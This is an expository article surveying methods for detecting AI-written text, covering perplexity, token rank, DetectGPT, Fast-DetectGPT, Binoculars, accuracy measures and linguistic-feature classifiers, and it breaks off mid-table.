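# Detecting AI-written text from statistical patterns that readers cannot name

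## What a detector measures and what it means to name a cue

AI-text detection means deciding, from a finished text alone, whether it was written by a person or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some detection software now does this with few mistakes. Most people do poorly when they try to tell by reading, and those who do well often struggle to say what they noticed. Unlike detection, watermarking requires the cooperation of the model's owner, who plants a hidden pattern in the model's output.

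### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one of the four at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the word to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a sentence or a whole essay.

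Always taking the most probable token gives generic and repetitive prose. Sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities produces odd sentences, because each improbable token is rare but there are so many that some appear in every text. Developers therefore usually make the most probable tokens even more likely, commonly by setting a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before the program turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, while the probability of "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95, and the program picks it almost every time.

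### Log-probability, rank and perplexity

Anyone with a language model can run it over an existing text and record the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Detectors use several quantities calculated from these probabilities.

Token rank is the position of the actual next token in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least likely. If a writer continued "So long and thanks for" with "your", the token's rank would be 3. With a full vocabulary, ranks can run into the thousands. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), an early detection tool, sorted them into four bins: the top 10, the top 100, the top 1,000 and everything below.

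Log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. The probability of a whole text is a product of many small numbers and soon becomes too small to handle, so it is easier to add the tokens' log-probabilities. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the token was.

Perplexity condenses a whole text into one number for how badly the model predicted it, or, as researchers often put it, how surprising the text is to the model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

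perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text, the product of those probabilities is 0.0025. The inverse of that is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is about 4.5. The natural logarithms of the probabilities (−0.69, −1.61, −2.30 and −1.39) average −1.50, and e^1.50 gives the same answer. The model predicted this text roughly as well as if there had been four or five equally likely tokens at every step.

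Taking the Nth root makes perplexity comparable between long and short texts, but the value still depends on the model as well as the text. The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* shows this with a toy language of three colour words and the text "red red red red blue". The text's perplexity is 3 under a model that gives each colour a probability of one in three, but 1.89 under a model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. A detector seldom has access to the model that may have generated a text, so it usually computes these quantities with a different one.

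### From a score to a verdict

A detector gives each text a score, which is higher for texts that look more like AI writing, and labels a text as AI when its score passes a threshold. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the best possible score as log(P_A(x) / P_H(x)), where P_A(x) is the probability that an AI source produces the text x and P_H(x) is the probability that a human source does. Nobody knows these probabilities. There is not even a single human source to estimate, because a schoolchild in an examination and a scientist writing in a second language produce quite different prose, and AI models also differ from one another.

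Even with perfect knowledge some errors would remain, because some texts could come from either source. When AI and human texts are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can reach is half the overlap between the two distributions:

lowest error = ½ × Σ min(P_H(x), P_A(x)), summed over all possible texts

An overlap of 0.1 thus means that the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but doesn't change the overlap. Schnell also warns against reading too much into a figure such as "98% AI-generated", which may be a rescaled score, a percentile, or the share of sentences that look like AI. None of these is the probability that a machine wrote the text.

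Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, distinguish trained from zero-shot detectors. A trained detector is a classifier, usually a neural network, fitted to labelled examples of human and AI text. A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples, except perhaps to set its threshold. The simplest kind flags every text with a perplexity below some value.

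A detector is opaque if its score does not come from features a person can read, however accurate it is. A fine-tuned neural network is opaque in this sense. So is a perplexity threshold, because a network with millions or billions of internal settings produces every probability in its short formula. A trained detector need not be opaque. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, trained a simple classifier on 284 linguistic measurements, such as the frequency of named people and places, each of which has a definition a reader can look up.

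### How researchers measure accuracy

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Glimpse* (2024) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores above a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three AI texts score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

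Macro-F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. For each class it combines precision (the share of the detector's labels for that class that are right) with recall (the share of that class that the detector finds), then averages the results over the two classes. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector in the example flags all three AI texts and one human text, for a macro-F1 of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7 it flags only one AI text, and macro-F1 falls to 0.63, although the scores and the AUROC have not changed. The two measures can differ widely in practice. When El Attar and colleagues tested their classifier on kinds of writing and families of models that were both missing from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.951 but a macro-F1 of only 0.602. The classifier still ranked the texts well, but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

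A school or a newspaper usually cares most about avoiding false accusations, so researchers report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI. Researchers set the threshold so that this share is, say, 1%, and then measure what share of AI texts score above it. *AEyeDE* (2026) chooses the threshold on one set of texts and keeps it fixed when testing on another, which is sound practice. A detector can do much worse on this measure than its AUROC suggests. Tufts and colleagues found a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 on one task that caught fewer than 20% of the AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. A few human texts with very high scores are enough to cause this. In the example above, a cautious user has to set the threshold above the human text at 0.6, which leaves only one of the three AI texts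 to catch.

The caution needed depends on how common AI text is. Schnell imagines applying a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones to 10,000 essays. The table gives Schnell's two cases, which use the 5% false positive rate, and repeats the calculation for lower rates.

| Share of essays by AI | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
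|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 50% | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

When only one essay in a hundred is by AI, a detector that sounds excellent is wrong about five times out of six when it flags an essay, because even the small share of human essays it wrongly flags outnumbers the AI essays. But AI text is no longer rare everywhere. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) reports that 56% of applicants to an American master's program in 2025 had submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI. A flag is more likely to be correct there, but a strict threshold still misses some AI text. Isley and colleagues think their figure is too low for this reason, since makers of detectors accept more missed AI texts in order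 to avoid false alarms.

A false positive rate also holds only for the kind of text it was measured on. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on standard collections of human writing. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online came from a language model. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. These were very probably errors rather than early machine text, since a commercial detector from the same developer flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages, and neither was among the 1,593 of them that the open detector had flagged. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

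### Four ways a cue can go unnamed

A nameable cue is a property of a text that someone can describe well enough for another person to check for it, such as "every paragraph ends with a short sentence that restates it." The common remark that people cannot say what gives AI text away conflates four situations that have different remedies.

Sometimes the reader does not notice the cue. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a generated story that keeps repeating the name Pérez where a person would soon have written "he". A reader following the plot may well miss the repetition, but once someone points it out, it is easy to see and to look for in other texts.

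Sometimes the reader notices something but cannot describe it. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, compares this with experienced bird-watchers, who can identify a distant bird by its "jizz", a general look that they cannot break down into parts. Horsey argues that such judgments rest on separate features that introspection cannot reach, rather than being truly holistic. The best evidence comes from reading experiments in which people were asked whether a word named a flower. They often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have been turning letters into sounds without being aware of it. This is an argument by analogy, and it does not prove that every expert impression has parts. But if Horsey is right, a description exists in such cases even though the expert cannot supply it, and someone else may find it.

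Readers can also describe some cues that they cannot compute by reading. The type-token ratio, a measure of how varied a vocabulary is, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. An 800-word essay with 400 different words has a ratio of 0.50, and one with 360 has a ratio of 0.45. Few readers would notice that difference, but a program can calculate it easily. Readers cannot compute token rank either, and Gehrmann and colleagues tested whether showing it to them helped. They gave 35 students five texts to judge, then a brief tutorial and five more texts in which colours marked the rank of each word. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The coloured texts always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain.

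The last possibility is that no description exists that another person could apply. A detector's score might add up thousands of slight tendencies, none strong enough to matter alone and none with a name. This is the only one of the four situations in which the signal strictly cannot be put into words. It is also the hardest to establish, because failing to find a description doesn't prove that none exists.

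One way to search for cues that can be named is to build a detector from question features, which are numbers obtained by answering plain-language questions about a text, such as "does the narrator state the moral?" The detection gap is the difference in accuracy between an opaque detector and a detector built from question features on the same texts.

### Sexing day-old chicks

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words, such as how to recognise a face. In 1966, he summarised the idea by saying that we can know more than we can tell.

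A common example is sexing newly hatched chicks. Egg producers want to remove the males before spending money on feed, but the visible differences, such as the comb, take weeks to appear. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy by glancing at each bird's underside. Horsey reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, investigated whether the skill could be put into words. They watched and interviewed a sexer who had handled 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked the sexer to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 printed pictures. The part was a bump about the size of a pinhead, which bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. On a single sheet, they explained where to find the bump and compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and the pointed kind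 of female shape to an upside-down pine tree.

Before seeing the instruction sheet, novices judged the 18 pictures correctly 60.5% of the time. After about a minute with the sheet, and with no feedback on their answers, they were right 84% of the time. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. A second group of novices, who took the test twice without the sheet, did slightly worse the second time. The instruction also changed which pictures novices got wrong. The picture-by-picture correlation between novices and professionals rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This is stronger evidence than the rise in accuracy because it suggests that the novices were now using much the same cue as the professionals.

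The sheet did not turn the novices into professionals or teach them to handle a chick. The pictures deliberately showed rare and difficult types, and the professionals, who were used to live birds, could not press on the tissue to make the shape clearer. The professionals had needed about two months to reach 95% accuracy and years more to master the unusual types, for which the simple rule may fail. Biederman and Shiffrar accept that some categories may have no simple contrast, so people have to compare each case with remembered examples or weigh many cues at once. They add that people are slow and inaccurate at judging matters of degree, such as length or curvature. Readers have the same difficulty judging a type-token ratio.

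Still, one page was enough to describe a large part of a skill reputed to be impossible to describe. Some of the sexers had already been calling males "round" and females "pointy", but none remembered seeing a diagram of the difference in training. An expert's inability to explain a judgment is therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists.

Whether the same holds for AI text depends on what detectors pick up, and there are three main views. Gehrmann and colleagues took the signal to be a pattern in token probabilities, because language models choose their most probable candidates too often. The results of El Attar and colleagues support a second view, that AI text differs from human text in ordinary features of vocabulary and grammar that a linguist can name and count. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, raise a third possibility, that trained detectors may learn patterns specific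 to the models and datasets in their training examples.

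## The view that the signal lies in token probabilities

According to the first view, detectors pick up on how probable the tokens in a text are. A language model writes by choosing among probable tokens, while a person starts from something they want to say, so the model favors likely tokens slightly more than a person does. One token isn't enough to identify a machine, but over several hundred tokens this preference forms a pattern that a program can measure, even though readers can't see it.

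Such a preference adds up quickly, as the opening "So long and thanks for" and its four possible continuations show. If a program samples from the unadjusted probabilities, the log-probability of the token it picks averages −1.21. At a temperature of 0.5, the average is −1.02. The difference of 0.19 is well within the normal variation at a single position, where the standard deviation is 0.53. Over 100 positions like this one, the difference grows to 19 but the standard deviation only to 5.3, so the text's total log-probability is about 3.6 standard deviations above the average for unadjusted sampling. This is why detectors of this kind generally do better on longer texts.

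### GLTR and the coloured display

Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR on the premise that a system must draw mostly on its most probable words to write fluently. Their tool computes each word's probability and rank, as well as the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, so it is low when one word gets nearly all of the probability.

The main display colours each word by its rank bin, from green for the most likely words through yellow and red to purple for the least likely. One example is a story about unicorns written by the largest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. When a much smaller version of GPT-2 ranked the words, the story had no purple words and very few red ones. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had many more of both.

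To check that their examples were typical, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush collected 50 articles from each of six sources. Three were human: children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. The other three were GPT-2 at two different settings and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for writing up local sports results and elections. They trained simple classifiers on four sources at a time and tested them on the other two. A classifier using only the share of words in each bin of the model's ranking of likely next words reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for word counts. Human writers used words from outside the model's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machines did. Unlike the machines, they often used such words even where the model predicted the next word with near certainty.

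The students whose accuracy rose in the reader test were taking a university course on language processing. Without the colours, they judged 56% of the texts to be human-written, though only 40% were, and they mistook Heliograf's reports for human writing more often than GPT-2's prose. It is unknown whether the colours taught them to notice anything in the writing, because they did not afterwards judge a new set of texts without colours.

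### Settings that fool people help machines

If the signal lies in an excess of likely tokens, restricting a model to likely tokens should make its text easier for software to detect. It should also make the text more convincing to people, since it removes the odd word choices that they notice. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) tested both predictions with GPT-2 in three settings. In the first, the model could choose any token. In the second, called top-k sampling, it could choose only from the 40 most probable. In the third, called nucleus sampling, it could choose only from the most probable tokens that together made up 96% of the probability.

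For each setting, they fine-tuned BERT, a neural network often used to classify text, on about 250,000 generated passages and as many human-written ones from the web. They also asked university students to judge passages after working through ten examples as a group. The table gives the results for passages of 192 tokens.

| Tokens GPT-2 could choose | Students' accuracy | BERT's accuracy | BERT's AUROC |
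|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 most probable | 64% | 88% | 0.99 |
| Those making up 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% | 0.89 |
| All | 71% | 79% | 0.92 |

Text from the 40-token setting was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for BERT. Top-k sampling rules out the unlikely words that lead to odd sentences, which people spot quickly, but it makes common words too common, an imbalance people are poor at noticing. At the start of a text, 500 different tokens accounted for up to 80% of the choices under top-k sampling, while the same share took at least 1,100 tokens in human writing and the other two settings.

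The pattern also varied with the sampling method. A BERT detector trained on top-k text was right only 43.8% of the time on text from unrestricted sampling, which is worse than guessing.

Ippolito and colleagues also tried GLTR's method on their passages, sorting the ranks into four bins, and obtained an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56. They had used the same GPT-2 model to generate and rank text, which should have made detection easier. They attribute the low score to their human passages, which came from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training data, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues had used books, newspapers and scientific abstracts. If they are right, part of the original 0.87 reflected how much those genres differed from GPT-2's training data rather than who wrote the texts. Raw ranks and probabilities reflect both genre and authorship, and later detectors tried to separate the two.

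### DetectGPT: comparing a text with altered versions of itself

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed judging a text against close variants of itself, which share its topic and genre. They expected small changes to AI text usually to make it less probable under the model that wrote it, because the model had already settled on wording it favoured. Changes to human text might raise or lower its probability. The method has four steps:

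1. A second model, T5, which fills gaps in text, replaces random two-word stretches covering about 15% of the words. Repeating this produces around 100 altered versions.
2. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every altered version.
3. The program subtracts the mean log-probability of the altered versions from that of the original.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities.

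In symbols, where μ is that mean and σ that standard deviation:

score(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Suppose a text has a log-probability of −50, and its altered versions average −58 with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is the gap divided by the standard deviation, 8/4, or 2.0. A second text has a log-probability of −80, and its altered versions average −82 with the same standard deviation, so it scores 0.5. With a threshold of 1, a detector would label the first text as AI and the second as human. The second text would also have scored 2.0 if its altered versions had averaged −88, because the score depends on the gap between a text and its altered versions, not on the text's log-probability alone.

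This quantity is known as probability curvature because of what it looks like geometrically. Imagine a landscape in which similar texts lie close together and height stands for log-probability. From the top of a hill every step leads down. On an even slope some steps lead up and others down, and on average they cancel out. For small random steps z that are equally likely in opposite directions, Mitchell and colleagues show that

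f(x) − mean of f(x + z) ≈ −½ tr(H)

Here f is the log-probability, and H is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature over all directions. At a peak it is negative, which makes the score positive. Mathematicians would say that AI text lies where the curvature is negative, although a high score is often called positive curvature. Text does not change smoothly, so the formula is an interpretation of the method rather than a proof that it works.

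The altered versions must also be plausible sentences, because replacing words at random would make nearly any text less probable, whoever wrote it. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced words at random, detection was poor, and it improved as they used larger and better gap-filling models.

The DetectGPT paper tested its method on five generators, with each model scoring its own text. On news articles, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97, against 0.87 for the best older statistic. The advantage was smaller on Wikipedia paragraphs (0.92 against 0.87) and almost disappeared on stories (0.97 against 0.96). Text from larger generators was sometimes harder to detect. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, the AUROC was 0.99 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) but 0.79 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

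Mitchell and colleagues compare the effect to an unintended watermark. A person would regard many wordings of a sentence as equally good, but the model consistently favors one of them, which makes its text detectable. This is perhaps the best argument for a signal that readers cannot name, since the favored wording need not be wrong or even unusual.

### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each token with its alternatives

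DetectGPT is slow because changing one word changes the context of every word after it, so the scoring model has to process each altered version from the beginning. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) leave the text unchanged and consider which other tokens the model might have chosen at each position. One pass through the text supplies all the probabilities needed.

After "So long and thanks for", the average log-probability of a sampled token was −1.21. If the text continues with "all", whose log-probability is −0.82, the writer's choice is 0.39 above that average. If it continues with "that", at −2.53, it is 1.31 below. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

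score(x) = (Σ log p(xⱼ | earlier tokens) − μ̃) / σ̃

The mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ now describe totals for alternative tokens, drawn independently at each position with the original text as context. The program can estimate both values from 10,000 such alternatives or calculate them exactly. Bao and colleagues report that AI texts typically score around 3 and human texts close to 0.

If a generator sampled from exactly the probabilities used for scoring, its text would by definition score zero on average. A clearly positive score therefore means that the generator picks likely tokens more often than those probabilities imply, as it would at a low temperature.

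In one comparison, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT took about 4 minutes. Fast-DetectGPT was also more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.99 against 0.96 for DetectGPT across five generators that scored their own text.

When a single model both samples and scores, the numerator is the text's log-probability plus the total entropy of the model's predictions. On the same texts, log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.87, and entropy alone had 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But entropy does measure how surprising the next token should be at each point, and so how much of the surprise comes from the context.

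### Binoculars: correcting for the missing prompt

A detector normally sees a chatbot's answer but not the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call the resulting difficulty the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A capybara among black holes is expected given that request but very surprising without it, so the text looks human to a detector that relies on perplexity.

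Binoculars divides the surprise of the actual text by the amount of surprise that two language models would lead one to expect in the same place:

score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The first model, the observer, supplies the log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually occur. The second model, the performer, reads the same text and assigns a probability q to every token v in the vocabulary at each position. The log-cross-perplexity is the observer's average surprise at those predictions:

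log-cross-perplexity = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ qᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

For Binoculars, Hans and colleagues used two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. If both were the same model, the denominator of the Binoculars score would be that model's entropy. Binoculars thus makes nearly the same comparison as Fast-DetectGPT, except that it divides actual surprise by expected surprise instead of subtracting one from the other.

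The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, higher than the average for either human or AI writing. But its Binoculars score was 0.73, well below 0.901, the threshold under which the detector labels a text as AI. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a log-cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Once an astrophysicist capybara is in the story, both models spread their probabilities over many possible next tokens, which raises both the log-perplexity and the log-cross-perplexity. GPT-4's choices were still less surprising than the performer's predictions. A human text with the same log-perplexity but a log-cross-perplexity of 2.2 would score 1.0, about the human average.

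The correction is only partial because cross-perplexity at any position depends on the words before it. It can account for the uncertainty after the first "capybara", but not for how unexpected that word was.

Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.01% of human texts, without having trained on any text from ChatGPT. It also detected about 90% of a varied set of GPT-4 answers. Hans and colleagues suggest that one pair of models can detect text from many others because the models have similar designs and learned from much the same web pages.

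"Spotting LLMs with Binoculars" also tests the detector on predictable human text. The US Constitution scored 0.76, deep in the AI range, because language models have nearly memorised it, and Binoculars labelled three of eleven famous texts as AI. Earlier researchers had found that commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48–76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners. Correcting the essays' grammar did not change its accuracy.

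### How these detectors stand in 2026

The results so far come from models that have long been superseded. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues ran four ready-made detectors on two large benchmarks in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). COLING pairs human texts with the output of 41 language models, and RAID covers 11 models and eight kinds of writing. Two of the detectors were Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. The third, SpecDetect, analyses how token log-probabilities fluctuate along a text. The fourth, ReMoDetect, uses a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, so it is not really a probability method. For comparison, the last row of the table shows results for Gemma 2, a neural network that Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned on COLING's training texts. COLING's development set resembles those training texts, but its test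 set and RAID do not.

| Detector | AUROC, COLING development | AUROC, COLING test | AUROC, RAID | AI texts caught, COLING test | AI texts caught, RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.758 | 0.867 | 0.850 | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.833 | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| SpecDetect | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.916 | 56.4% | 77.3% |
| ReMoDetect | 0.765 | 0.916 | 0.732 | 75.0% | 44.1% |
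| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 | 53.2% | 74.9% |

The last two columns use a false positive rate of 5%, which is far too high for accusing anyone, and the detectors still missed a fifth or more of the AI texts. The fine-tuned network did far better than the ready-made detectors on material like its training data. But it caught fewer AI texts than any of them on the COLING test set, and three of the four did slightly better than it on RAID. Token probabilities are thus a weaker signal than the early results suggested, but they hold up comparatively well on unfamiliar text.

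*Detecting the Machine*, a March 2026 benchmark by Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, reports that text from modern models has lower perplexity than human text, as Gehrmann and colleagues had assumed in 2019. On one set of answers to questions, GPT-2 gave the human answers a median perplexity of 44 and ChatGPT's answers a median of 11. On another set, the medians were 40 for people and 18 for Mistral-7B, an open model. The paper describes a "polarity inversion" in the perplexity signal, but the term refers only to the detector's score. A detector that treats high perplexity as a sign of AI will rank most pairs of texts the wrong way round, and reversing its score gives an AUROC of about 0.91.

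Baidya and colleagues matched the human and AI answers for length, so length cannot explain the difference. Using a larger model to compute perplexity barely changed the results. However, all the texts were answers to questions, and the two models that generated the AI answers were already old by 2026.

But the direction of a probability signal can change. Gehrmann and colleagues noted that a 2008 study of entropy had found the opposite of their own result, and attributed the change to better language models. The direction appears to have changed again with ChatGPT. Mitchell and colleagues counted high entropy as a sign of AI because that worked slightly better for most of the generators they tested. By that rule, Bao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.27 on ChatGPT's text, so its text usually had lower entropy than human text. An entropy threshold chosen for the earlier models would therefore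 have done worse than chance on ChatGPT.

The newest approach measures how scrambling a text changes its perplexity. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, reason that sentences written by language models follow closely from one another, so reordering them should disrupt AI text more than human text. Their program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text has only one sentence. It computes the text's perplexity before and after shuffling, using a fairly small model, and combines the two numbers in five ways, including their difference and their ratio. It checks whether each of the five values is more typical of human or AI texts of the same kind, and classifies the text by majority vote.

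On the RAID benchmark, Luminol-AIDetect wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of AI texts, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%. On news articles in 18 languages, Luminol-AIDetect missed 8.7% of the AI texts, Fast-DetectGPT 58% and Binoculars 82%.

La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot, but it needs labelled human and AI texts from each kind of writing to learn what is typical, so it was tested on genres it had already been trained on. They also report far better results for Binoculars on RAID than Dugan and colleagues, who found that it missed about 21% of AI texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. The two teams may have used samples of very different difficulty. La Cava and Tagarelli's figures are therefore more useful for comparing detectors with each other than for predicting how many errors to expect.

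It is also unclear whether shuffling reveals anything new about how machines organise a text. The ratio of shuffled to original perplexity may work partly because AI text has lower perplexity to begin with. If shuffling adds 4 to the perplexity of both an AI text at 10 and a human text at 30, the ratio is 1.40 for the AI text and only 1.13 for the human text.

### Unknown generators and post-training

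DetectGPT's original argument was about a model scoring its own text, but outside experiments a detector usually has to use a different model. A text can be more probable than slight rewordings of it under the model that wrote it, but not under another. In Bao and colleagues' tests, using a different model lowered DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.96 to 0.87 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.99 to 0.97. When a different model scored text from GPT-4, the figures were 0.62 and 0.91.

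*Glimpse* partly solves this problem by estimating the probabilities that a closed model's company does not reveal, so that Fast-DetectGPT can use that model instead of a substitute. This helps most when someone already suspects that a particular model wrote the text.

Detection rates can vary widely with the model that wrote the text, even when the kind of writing stays the same. Dugan and colleagues tested the four ready-made detectors on peer reviews for machine-learning conferences, with a false positive rate of 1%. Binoculars caught 99.1% of the reviews by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, but only 34.5% of those by GPT-4o. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 85.4% to 10.6%. ReMoDetect, the only one of the four that scores texts with a reward model, still caught 89.6% of GPT-4o's reviews. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of these comparisons includes a model released in 2026.

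Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, also weakens the assumption. Before post-training, a model's probabilities are estimates of what would come next in text like its training data. Post-training then rewards the model for answers that people prefer. As a result, its most probable wording may no longer be what a substitute model rates as probable, especially if the substitute has not had similar post-training.

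This does not always make detection harder. Bao and colleagues found that plain log-probability, computed with a substitute model, had an AUROC of 0.94 on ChatGPT's text. It had reached only 0.87 when older generators scored their own text, although the two tests used slightly different kinds of writing. DetectGPT, by contrast, dropped to 0.82 on ChatGPT's text, and log-probability fell to the same figure on GPT-4's. ChatGPT's answers seem to have been very predictable overall but not to have been on the local probability peaks that DetectGPT is designed to detect. Mitchell and colleagues had suggested that post-training might keep AI text different from human text even as models improved, and these results fit that idea, though a given formula may not measure the difference.

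Baidya and colleagues argue more directly that post-training matters, but their evidence is weak. They tested a score that subtracts a small model's log-probability for a text from a large model's. It had an AUROC of 0.69 on Mistral-7B's answers and 0.50 on ChatGPT's. They attribute the failure on ChatGPT to its extensive post-training and greater size. But the Mistral model they used had also been trained to follow instructions, and ordinary perplexity worked about equally well on both models' answers. The failure may therefore have more to do with that particular score than with post-training.

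The probability view is right that AI text has often been measurably more predictable than human text, and that people don't notice this when they read. It is weaker as a complete account of what detectors pick up, because the generator, the scoring model and the human texts used for comparison all affect the size of the signal and, for entropy, even its direction.

A probability also doesn't show why a word was predictable. The reason might be a repeated name, a stock phrase or an overused common word, any of which a person could describe. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that Binoculars gives no explanation for its results. In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, a classifier that only counted how often each token appeared reached an AUROC of 0.87 on top-k text. The best version of the method based on the model's token ranks, which used 50 bins instead of four, reached only 0.76.

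## The view that ordinary words and grammar carry the signal

In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, counting tokens worked better than ranking them. This fits the second view, that AI text differs from human text in features linguists could name long before language models existed, such as how often a writer uses a particular word, turns verbs into nouns or repeats vocabulary. If so, token probabilities would measure these features indirectly, and a person with the right list of features and a program to count them could match an opaque detector.

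### The grammar of chatbots

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, tested whether models can match the grammar of a text they are asked to continue. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic articles to fiction and podcast transcripts. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They compared each continuation with the second human passage, which kept topic, genre and length much the same. For the comparison, they measured 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had developed, starting in the 1980s, to describe how kinds of speech and writing differ.

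GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "the team won, securing a place in the final", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used "that" clauses as subjects ("that she left surprised him") 2.6 times as often, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used passives that leave out who did the action about half as often as people did. It used the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages, whatever the genre.

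A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then used the 66 features to predict whether a person or one of the six models wrote each passage. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. It mislabeled only 4.2% of AI passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as AI. Classifiers that only had to distinguish human writing from one model's writing were typically right 93–98% of the time, even on a second collection of texts.

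The experiment included Llama 3 models before and after post-training. The earlier versions used most features at close to human rates, and a simple classifier that adds up the features could tell their text from human writing only about 75% of the time. On text from the post-trained versions, the classifier did about as well as the random forests. Since the two versions share the same original training, comparing them gives much better evidence that post-training creates a recognisable style than Baidya and colleagues' comparison of two unrelated models.

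### Telling models apart by their words

If vocabulary carries so much of the signal, it should also reveal which model wrote a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They fine-tuned a neural network on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. The network identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

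To find out where this information lay, they removed parts of the responses and trained the network again on what was left.

| What was left of each response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
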